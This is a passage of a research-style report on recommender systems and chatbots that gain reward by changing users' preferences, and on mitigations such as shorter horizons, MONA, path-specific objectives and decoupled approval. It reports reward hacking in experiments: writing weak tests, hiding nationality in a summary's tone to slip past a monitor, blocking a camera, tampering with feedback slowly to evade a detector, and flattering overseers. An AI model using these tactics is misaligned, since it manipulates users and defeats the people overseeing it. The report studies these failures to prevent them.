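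Carroll and colleagues say they chose values that seem plausible as the output of a reward-learning method. They also use the problem of scale to criticize real-time reward, which adds up scores from different selves. In another of their examples, one self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the other scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the second gives higher scores to everything, so the best policy under real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last. Over three steps it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing.

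Carroll and colleagues argue against one possible defense of real-time reward, that original Bob should object more strongly the longer his conversion would last. If he scored it at −100 for every step he would spend as a conspiracy theorist, the system would never gain reward by converting him. But they reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme forever.

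Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's example with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energized she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike. A designer could add information to the model to distinguish them, but would first have to know what makes one kind of influence acceptable and the other not.

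The main defense of the examples is that they are existence proofs. The claim that scoring by initial preferences removes any reason to change them is about every case, so a single counterexample like Derek refutes it, even if he is unusual. A single counterexample also refutes the idea that people's judgments in hindsight are always a safe guide. The payoffs in the examples therefore don't need to be typical.

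An existence proof can't show how often the problem occurs, how large it is, or whether training would find the harmful policy. In these examples, Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy with every reward function and transition known, whereas a real system has to learn from limited data. They argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because if the choice between selves is hard even then, better data won't settle it. They are right about which self should judge, but a developer can't use the argument to predict whether a particular chatbot will manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues call for studies with real human data to answer that question.

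Some of the assumptions in Bob's story can be tested. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. Language models could persuade people to believe such theories, so at least some people can be converted as Bob was. For a system to gain from converting people under real-time reward, the new believers would also have to value its later outputs more than they would have if left alone, and by enough to offset the reward lost in persuading them.

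## Shorter and longer optimization horizons

In the worked example, a feed of sensational items gets 3 clicks from the first ten items and 0.8 from each later one. Over a horizon of H items, where H is at least 10, it gets 3 + 0.8(H − 10) clicks, and a varied feed gets 0.5H. Changing the user's taste pays when

3 + 0.8(H − 10) > 0.5H, which means H > 16.7

The sensational feed is still behind after 16 items, with 7.8 clicks to the other feed's 8, but it is ahead after 17, with 8.6 to 8.5. It loses 2 clicks over the first ten items and gains 0.3 on each later one, so it needs seven later items to make up the loss. If the new click rate were 51% instead of 80%, the sensational feed would be ahead only beyond 210 items.

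Training this recommender with a horizon of 16 items or fewer would remove the incentive. Shortening the horizon doesn't work for every kind of influence, because some kinds increase the reward immediately.

### Why long horizons favor influence

Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this calculation for real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. Their theorem covers deterministic DR-MDPs with finitely many states and two preference states, an original one and a changed one. The person moves to the changed state only if the system takes a particular influencing action, and never moves back.

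Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run. Influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon if, for some positive number ε,

r̄(best policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε

Longer horizons favor influence because the system forgoes a fixed amount of reward, C, to change preferences, while the gain from the change grows with every step. Over H steps, influence earns roughly εH − C more than leaving preferences alone, where ε is the difference in average reward per step. This lead is positive once H is large enough. In the worked example, the averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so ε is 0.3. C is 5 because the first ten items get 5 fewer clicks than they would at the new rate. The lead is therefore 0.3H − 5, as before.

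These assumptions simplify reality, where attempts at influence sometimes fail or backfire, people change for reasons unrelated to the system, and most people have more than two possible tastes. The theorem doesn't even cover Bob, who stops believing conspiracy theories when the system stops showing them, although a long horizon favors converting him too.

Irreversibility probably matters less than it seems, because a temporary change in taste can still raise the average number of clicks if it lasts long enough to make up for those lost while producing it. Suppose the new taste in the worked example wears off after m items, and the recommender then has to show ten more unpopular items to bring it back. The average over each cycle is (3 + 0.8m)/(10 + m) clicks per item, which is above 0.5 if the taste lasts for at least seven items.

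The theorem doesn't give a single horizon at which influence becomes worthwhile. Its condition also fails if users with the new taste eventually quit the app, because they then average zero clicks in the long run.

### What a shorter horizon changes

Shortening the horizon can affect influence in three ways, according to Carroll and colleagues.

A short optimization horizon can prevent a system from learning some ways to influence users. Suppose a user's taste changes after they see ten sensational items. If every training session ends after five items, no user reaches that point, and training never produces data on what a changed user would click on. A short horizon also rules out some influence that people would welcome, such as teaching someone a difficult idea, which takes many steps.

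It can also make influence that is still possible unprofitable, as in sessions of 10 to 16 items.

The third effect works against the developer, because a system with a short horizon doesn't account for the long-run harm of influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. With invented numbers, suppose a trusting user clicks on 60% of clickbait and 50% of honest headlines. After one piece of clickbait, the user loses trust for good and clicks on 20% of clickbait and 30% of honest headlines. A myopic recommender starts with clickbait, because 60% is higher than 50%, then switches to honest headlines. It gets 30.3 clicks from 100 items, compared with 50 if it had shown only honest headlines.

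Looking two items ahead is enough to avoid this. Clickbait followed by an honest headline gets 0.9 clicks, and two honest headlines get 1. A recommender that plans for a fixed-length session still has a reason to end with clickbait, since there are no later clicks to lose, but one that always looks at least two items ahead does not. Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences would not help, because the trusting user likes clickbait best. The optimal policy under that objective shows clickbait forever and ignores the lost trust.

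### YouTube's move away from clicks

YouTube's history shows why a company might want a longer horizon. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explained that the site had been choosing recommendations by how many clicks they received, and that time watched was a better sign of engagement. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* added that the old approach had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. A YouTube spokeswoman later told Fortune (2019) that the purpose of the switch to watch time was to reduce deceptive clickbait. The switch mainly changed the metric, but it also made the system count what happened in the minutes after a click.

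YouTube later trained a recommender by reinforcement learning over longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by the Google researcher Minmin Chen, report that YouTube did this partly to avoid clickbait and that it tested the idea successfully. But Chen also said the algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The New Statesman, which quoted the remark in 2019, described the algorithm as a way to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site.

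The same change of horizon may have discouraged clickbait and encouraged a slower kind of influence, but the public evidence is not enough to tell how much of either happened. One correction to the algorithm raised watch time by 0.85%, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the published work doesn't isolate any gain from shaping users' later states.

YouTube now describes its goal as long-term user value. According to PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that the company doesn't assume all viewing time is valuable and uses surveys to separate time spent from satisfaction. Surveys may reveal drawbacks that watch time doesn't, but they can't show whether users are satisfied because the site has changed what they want.

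Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical recommender that could use clickbait or build addictive habits. In the invented examples above, a horizon of one item favors clickbait, a horizon of more than about 17 items favors changing the user's taste, and anything in between favors neither. A developer who knew these numbers could choose a horizon of ten items, but nobody knows them for real users, and they surely differ between users.

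There may be no safe range of horizons, or the safe range may lie at the long end. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third, with the reward falling by one point each step after that. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

### When one step is enough

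Researchers have given apparently contradictory advice about horizons. Krueger and colleagues, and later Carroll and colleagues in 2023, recommended keeping systems myopic. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, described systems with an incentive to influence people within a single step. Chen's case for YouTube was that a longer horizon removes bad incentives. They can all be right, because they have different kinds of influence in mind:

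| When influence pays | Example | One-step horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs reward now, gains more later | Ten sensational items | No incentive | Incentive |
| Gains reward now, costs more later | Clickbait | Incentive | No incentive |
| Gains reward now, with no later cost in the reward | Flattery that users never come to resent | Incentive | Incentive |

The last row is the most troublesome for chatbots, since no choice of horizon helps.

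Carroll and colleagues also examine a *myopic reward* objective, which chooses each action to maximize the expected value of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₜ is the person's preference state just before the action. Under this objective, the system leaves the original Bob alone, but if he has already been converted, it keeps him that way. It pushes ambitious Derek into poetry because he approves of the step and his later misery doesn't count. It never nudges a tired Diana to exercise, even though she would be glad of it afterwards.

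Real ratings are less protective than this objective because people usually rate an answer after it has affected them, according to θₜ₊₁. Language models trained one turn at a time have learned to manipulate simulated users.

### Systems that are myopic only in name

A recommender can choose one item at a time and still optimize for the distant future. Krueger and colleagues studied outer loops that can cause this, but the quantity the model predicts can cause it too. In 2016 YouTube chose each video greedily, but it ranked videos by expected watch time over the whole session, including everything the user would watch afterwards.

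Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each retraining uses the latest data to estimate how well the current policy does from each situation, and choosing the item with the highest prediction then improves the policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges to the best long-horizon policy.

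In the worked example, suppose the model predicts total clicks for the rest of the session, and the data always include a few users at every stage of exposure to sensational items. The recommender starts with varied items only:

1. The first retraining reveals that users who have already seen ten sensational items click on more of them, so the recommender shows them to those users.
2. The next retraining reveals that a user who has seen nine is worth pushing to ten, because many clicks now follow.
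3. Each further round extends the plan back by one item. After eleven rounds, the recommender shows sensational items to new users from the start.

No single choice in this process looks like a plan to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues caution that the effect could be weaker in practice because predictions are noisy, users change in the meantime, and companies filter and re-rank the results. Still, the effective horizon of a system like this is probably closer to the longest horizon in its metrics than to one step.

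### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted learner

Pure myopia makes a system worse at anything that takes planning. Google DeepMind's *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes getting the foresight from an overseer instead. MONA chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. A far-sighted plan can then succeed only if each of its steps looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

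The DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments designed to allow reward hacking, which means that a system earns high reward for behaviour its designers don't want.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass, so its measured reward was high but its code scored poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the thorough tests. The team ran each method ten times with the same ratings, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code could reinforce the choice of tests.

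This is the closest of the three to influencing a person, because the model shapes the tests in the first step and those tests are then used to judge the second. A recommender might similarly shape the θ that determines later clicks.

In the loan experiment, the same kind of model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without it, and changing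 the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

In the third environment, a grid, the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the team's released data, that a small neural network hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. In a simpler version of the agent, longer horizons made hacking more likely. When the team added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

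These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the team based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The hacking returned because the learner learned to steer the frozen model through the summary's tone. As with YouTube's session watch time, the learner optimized only its immediate reward, but that reward depended on what happened later.

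### If the overseer can be influenced

MONA removes the incentive to influence an overseer in order to raise later ratings, but not the incentive to influence the current rating. Suppose a chatbot can flatter its overseer in a way that lowers the current rating by 1 point and raises each of the next ten by half a point. Ordinary training rewards this flattery because the net gain is 4 points, while MONA penalizes it because only the immediate loss counts. If the flattery instead raises the current rating by a point, both methods reward it.

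The *MONA* paper concedes that an agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will lead to good results, and that the method can't prevent sycophancy, in which a chatbot chooses the answer that matches a user's beliefs over the true one. Letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer decides can make the problem worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's wider safety plans, also accepts that a very capable agent could exploit approval, though it expects myopic training to reduce the opportunities considerably.

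The DeepMind team's main advice is to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. This helps with long, complicated actions, but it may not prevent flattery, which can take only a single sentence.

Choosing an overseer who is not the user probably helps more. The chatbot then has no direct incentive to change the user's θ, and the overseer can reject an answer that seems designed to do so. An overseer can also consider harms that a myopic system would miss, such as the trust lost through clickbait. But an overseer who cares only about clicks might approve of ten sensational items because they will change the user's taste, and the recommender would learn to show them. Under MONA, then, the overseer decides which of the user's selves should count.

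In practice, the approval would probably come from a reward model. Heath tried something similar in the grid environment. With the best learned overseer, the agent did no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because the agent mostly failed to learn the box-pushing task, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

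None of the MONA experiments includes a human overseer whose preferences could change, so they support the claim about multi-step plans much better than any claim about influence within a single step.

### How common long-horizon training has become

Developers have good reasons to train systems with longer horizons. The DeepMind team expected MONA to rule out brilliant moves that no human would have approved in advance, and in 2025 it didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training over many turns helps mainly with carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than with choosing better single actions. Those abilities are the most likely to be lost with a one-step horizon, unless an overseer can supply the foresight.

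In October 2025, *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* described rewarding single responses as the typical way to train chatbots on human feedback, and said training on whole dialogues was often too resource-intensive for real-time updates. That has been changing as developers turn language models into agents, a trend that *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) links to a growing need for multi-turn training. In much of this training, the model interacts with computer terminals and websites rather than with people whose preferences it could influence.

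Some of it does involve users, though mostly simulated ones. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents to interact with users over many turns, and one of its methods credits each turn with discounted rewards from later turns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot to talk with a simulated patient, with up to four replies per conversation and a reward model scoring each reply. Despite the longer horizon, the chatbot learned some of the same reward hacks as in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one reply, which fits the last row of the table above. Training with simulated users can reveal only the kinds of influence that the simulator allows. If a simulated patient's preferences never change, the chatbot can't learn to increase its reward by changing them.

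Recommenders are further along toward longer horizons because companies already hold long records of user behavior. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains on five billion user interactions and aims to improve long-term satisfaction without extra data or computing power. Its estimates of long-term reward come partly from a learned model of user feedback, not from a live test. If methods like this work in production, data and computing requirements will no longer be much of a reason to have recommenders optimize only for the short term.

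## Removing preferences from the path to reward

Shortening the horizon discards all later rewards, whether they come from good planning or from a changed user. A developer can instead keep the long horizon and not count the rewards that come from changed preferences. In the worked example, 100 sensational items earn 75 clicks because the user's click rate rises from 30% to 80%. If the developer scores that feed as though the rate had stayed at 30%, its score is 30 clicks, below the varied feed's 50.

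### A frozen preference model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest using a model of the user to remove preferences from the path to reward. The developer trains the model separately, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks it predicts instead of actual clicks. The reward then depends on the items and the user's original preferences, so no path in the causal diagram runs from the action through the user's later preferences to the reward. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it tries to show items that suit the user.

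The protection works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, but ordinary click records include clicks from people whose tastes earlier recommendations have already changed. A frozen model that learned the 75% click rate from such users would again give the taste-changing feed a score of 75.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) makes a similar point using diagrams that also show what determines each variable's response to the others. If a developer trains the click model on past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions. The predicted clicks therefore depend on how users behave after being influenced, a link the simpler diagram omits. This matters most if the developer keeps retraining the model to keep it current, because each new version can reflect the effects of the recommender's own choices.

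To avoid this, Everitt, Carey and colleagues would train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Carey and colleagues had proposed either assuming that posts don't affect one another or collecting data by showing each user a single post. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post about this work, objects that the assumption is false in practice and that one post per user leaves very little training data. Recommendations could get much worse as a result, even as measured by user satisfaction.

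### Path-specific objectives

A frozen model is one case of a more general method. Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into delicate state and robust state. Delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Some delicate state, such as people's political views, has no acceptable ranking of its possible values. For other delicate state, designers could write a reward but couldn't enforce it, because the system might disable the code that penalizes it. Robust state is everything else, such as the bandwidth that a recommended video uses, which a designer can easily account for in the reward.

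In a recommender, the delicate state is θ. Farquhar and colleagues start with the full causal diagram and cut two kinds of arrow at every future step:

- the arrow from the action to the next θ
- the arrow from the robust state to the next θ, since the action could otherwise reach θ indirectly

The cut diagram keeps the arrows out of the preferences θ, so preferences still affect clicks and the system can still respond to them. By the graphical criterion, there is no instrumental control incentive on θ in this diagram. The influences represented by the removed arrows still exist in the real world, so the developer has to train the system on a score that matches the cut diagram.

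That score is a path-specific objective. For an action a, it is

U(a, π, θ_ā)

where U is the expected total reward, π is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards, and θ_ā is the sequence of preference states that the person would have had if the system had taken a default action ā instead. The system gets credit for everything the action does except what it does through θ.

In the worked example, let ā be the varied feed. The full effect of switching to the sensational feed is 75 − 50, a gain of 25 clicks. The path-specific effect is 30 − 50, a loss of 20. The 45-click difference is what the recommender would have gained by changing the user's taste.

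A path-specific objective resembles the initial reward objective, which scores every step by the person's first preferences. But the initial reward objective changes only the scoring. The system still predicts how the person's real preferences will develop and affect their behaviour, which is why the robot in the cooking game blocks the player's way to the onions. A path-specific objective replaces θ everywhere, including in the prediction of what the player will do next. The robot would plan as if the player's tastes couldn't be changed, so it would have no reason to protect them.

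### Choosing the default preferences

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate θ_ā:

| Method | Preferences used in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would develop under a trusted default policy | The developer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually change | The developer knows the usual trend |
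| Fixed state | Those the person has now, or had at the start | Preferences change little on their own |

Suppose a user's click rate on sensational items would rise from 30% to 60% after 50 items, whatever the recommender showed. With a permanently frozen model of the user, the recommender would never respond to the change. If it instead treated the user's current θ as fixed for each new decision, it would respond after the change but couldn't plan for it. A state baseline would let it plan ahead. If the user's taste depended on what they saw, the developer would need a policy baseline and would have to decide which policy to trust.

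Whichever method the developer chooses, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is considering. If it does, the action can again affect the reward through θ. If the developer uses the preferences that the system's actions will produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What experiments cannot measure

Experiments can measure path-specific effects over a single step, but Farquhar and colleagues show that they can't over longer periods. The difficulty arises when the action affects a variable that then affects the reward both through θ and along a path that bypasses θ. Calculating the path-specific effect requires this variable to take its real value along one path and its default value along the other, for the same person at the same time.

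Suppose a recommender shows a varied video by default but can show a sensational one instead. Half of users would finish the sensational video, and half would finish the varied one. Finishing either video changes a user's taste. A later item gets a click only from users who finished the video they were shown and still have their original taste.

The path-specific objective is the share of users who would click if they saw the sensational video but had the taste that the varied one would have left them with. This share is zero if the same people would finish both videos, because everyone who finishes the sensational video would also have finished the varied one, and that would have changed their taste. It is 50% if different people would finish each video. A randomized experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each user sees only one of the videos and half of each group finishes in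 both cases.

A developer can get an answer by adding an assumption, such as that finishing one video is independent of finishing the other, which gives 25%. In a simulator, the developer can also rerun the same user with the other video. A bad estimate may lead to poor recommendations, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change θ as long as the estimated preferences don't depend on the action.

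### When other variables reveal the change

Armstrong and Gorman found a different problem, which they illustrate with a tactic from a patent for mobile games. A game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buys one. To remove the incentive to influence the player's preferences, the developer predicts purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

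This works if the choice is between a plain sword and an equally good but flashier one. The player learns to use a sword in either match, and only the resulting ranking differs. Under the original ranking, the player is predicted to buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the game gains nothing by choosing the flashy one.

If the item is an expensive mace instead of the flashy sword, a player who loses to an opponent carrying one ranks the mace higher and also starts to learn how to use it. The ranking and the knowledge always change together, so the data contain nobody who learned about maces but kept the original ranking. A model could attribute the purchase of a mace to either change and fit the data perfectly. If it attributes the purchase to knowledge, restoring the original ranking doesn't change the predicted purchases, and the game keeps matching new players with opponents who carry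 maces.

One of the researchers behind the original proposal agreed that influence could still happen as a side effect and said they had adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to behave just as if it were trying to change the ranking.

In this report, θ includes both the ranking and the knowledge, so the developer should have replaced both. But a real recommender can't observe θ and has to estimate it from data such as click history. If the developer freezes the estimate while the click history keeps updating, a flexible model may still detect the user's changed taste from the history. Freezing the history too would prevent this, but the recommender would then have less information about what the user wants.

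### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier proposals also replace a delicate state with a value that the system can't influence:

| Proposal | What it uses in place of the influenced value | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's original preferences | Fixed state |
| Current-reward-function optimization | Today's reward function | Fixed state |
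| Counterfactual reward | The reward function that a default policy would have led to | Policy baseline |
| Decoupled approval | Feedback given after a separately chosen action | Policy baseline, using the system's own policy |
| Context swapping | Users from another copy of the environment | A loose form of policy baseline |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that the effects of current-reward-function optimization depend on what the system assumes about its own later behaviour. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, one kind of agent anticipates that visiting the user would correct its reward function and make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another kind plans as if its current reward function will always guide its actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It therefore receives the correction and collects diamonds. Only the second kind treats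 the delicate state as a path-specific objective would.

**Uninfluenceable learning.** Some systems learn their reward function from people while also trying to maximize it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a learning process uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R, after a history h of actions and observations, has the form

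P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The first factor specifies the right reward function for each world, and the system's actions don't appear in it. The history matters only as evidence about which world the system is in. The system can therefore learn the right reward function but can't change it.

A weaker condition is that the system can't change the *expected* reward function, whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggable. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1, and accepts the answer as final:

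- If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is independently equally likely to say either career, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The expected answer is the same for both parents, but the choice of parent can still decide the outcome.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child can simply choose the easier career.

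Unriggable processes can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a black win when it plays white, and for a white win when it plays black. Each reward function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

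Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. In one case, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An ordinary agent learned not to ask, because not asking left it with an equal mixture of the two reward functions. It went straight to the banker's money and scored 4.9 under that mixture, but −0.1 under the correct reward function. A second agent used the answer that the mother would have given under a default policy of going to ask her. It went to the doctor's square and scored 0.9.

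The second approach is counterfactual reward. Armstrong and colleagues explain it using the example of an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own function and put it in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximize the function that someone *would have* put there if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own. Similarly, a recommender could optimize for the preferences that a user would have had without it.

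Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that such an agent may still have an incentive to seek more information about the counterfactual, and could do so by unwelcome means such as interrogating the user. It may also ignore a real correction if it infers that the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want the guarantee therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, which conflicts with letting users change their minds.

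### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start with a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. The assistant might learn to change the user into someone who gives high ratings. To address this, they have the system draw two actions independently from its policy at each step, carry out one, and ask the user to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

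Suppose a user would give an honest answer 5 points and a flattering one 3, but receiving flattery adds 4 points to whatever the user rates next. If the user rates the answer they receive, a flattering answer gets 7 points and an honest one gets 5. With decoupling, the user rates an answer chosen independently of the one they receive. If the system flatters with probability p, an honest answer then gets an average rating of 5 + 4p and a flattering one gets 3 + 4p. The honest answer averages 2 points more for any p, because flattery raises both ratings by the same amount.

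Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling removes the incentive when tampering adds the same amount to every rating, but they think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If flattery raises only the ratings of flattering answers, and the system flatters with probability p, those answers get an average rating of 3 + 4p while honest ones stay at 5. A system that already flatters more than half the time would then learn to do it more, while one that flatters less often would learn to stop.

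They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. The results, averaged over two training runs, were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
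| Myopic approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows use policy-gradient training. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over standard training came with the switch to myopic approval, which removed any reason to seek out the blocks, though those agents still moved the blocks when they came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it.

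Uesato and colleagues also tried using a learned detector to penalize tampering, without decoupling. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped detection, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

Their approval signal came from a trained network, so no human rater's preferences could change. With a chatbot, people rate an answer after reading it, so decoupling protects the rating from the effects of other answers but not from the persuasive effect of the answer itself. Collecting ratings of single answers in advance and freezing a reward model does not help either, because those ratings already include that effect.

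### Testing path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method in a simple grid. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The last column shows the result if barging costs 11 points, a penalty that none of the agents received in training:

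| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random moves | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it expects no benefit from barging. If a random move knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short path. It responds to the delicate state, here the person's position, but doesn't try to change it to get more reward. The agent earns less reward than it would by barging, which is intentional because the reward function left out something the designers cared about. In this example they could have just penalized barging, but it is much harder to specify a penalty for influencing preferences.

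The second experiment reran the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues with its outer loop. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. They let the simulated users change, but calculated the selection scores with substitute interests. These were the users' initial interests, the interests they would have had after random recommendations, or those predicted by a simple rule in which favorite topics become slightly more popular.

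Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training time rose by less than 15%.

This also helps separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of more accurate recommendations, which the original experiment couldn't fully do. Here accuracy was similar, but users' interests drifted less when selection did not reward recommenders for changing them. This is good evidence that the outer loop had been selecting recommenders partly because of how they changed users.

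Context swapping did worse. It slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift, but it later improved accuracy and ended with more drift. Farquhar and colleagues explain that swapping only weakens the incentive, because recommenders eventually return to the same users.

In the simulation, every user's interests and the rules by which those interests change were known exactly. A real platform doesn't have this information and would have to estimate preferences from behaviour, which brings back the problems with click records and with variables that reveal changes in preferences.

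### Stability

A system with no incentive to change preferences may still change them. For the user who clicks on 60% of sensational items from the start, a path-specific objective favors the sensational feed, 60 to 50. The user's taste then changes just as it would under ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive to influence a stable state is enough to protect it.

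Users of the simulated news site become more interested in whatever they see, so even completely random recommendations caused some drift in their interests. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed each user the same topics more often. The path-specific objective removed only the drift that came from how recommendations were selected.

Whether real preferences are stable is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and face influences that pull in many directions. This argument is weaker for a personalized feed, which may pull a person in the same direction for years. They also describe how stability could fail. If the content that best matches someone's current views also radicalizes them, a recommender will radicalize them even if it only tries to match those views.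 It is hard to prove that a system is stable, although a single example like this can show that it is not.

The method also removes the incentive to change preferences in ways that people would welcome. If an AI fitness trainer calculates its reward as if Diana will always feel as she does when tired, it will never nudge her to exercise. A developer could leave her energy levels out of the delicate state, but would then be deciding which of her preferences the trainer may try to change.

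One way to limit preference drift is to measure how far preferences have moved and penalize the system for it. The penalty gives the system an incentive to keep preferences where they are, which a path-specific objective does not.

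## Limiting how far preferences may shift

To penalize preference change, a developer has to measure it, but users' preferences can't be observed directly. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed inferring preferences from users' past choices, predicting how a new recommender would change them, and penalizing changes that the developer has no particular reason to trust. The developer could do all of this before any user saw the new recommender.

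### Predicting what a new recommender would do

The method represents items and preferences as vectors, or lists of numbers. For a user with preferences θ, an item x has the score θ·x, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement. It is calculated by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. Engagement is high when the two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions.

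They assume that the developer knows how preferences lead to choices. Given a selection of items, the user picks x with a probability proportional to

(share of the selection that is x) × e^(β θ·x)

where β measures how consistently the user picks what they like best.

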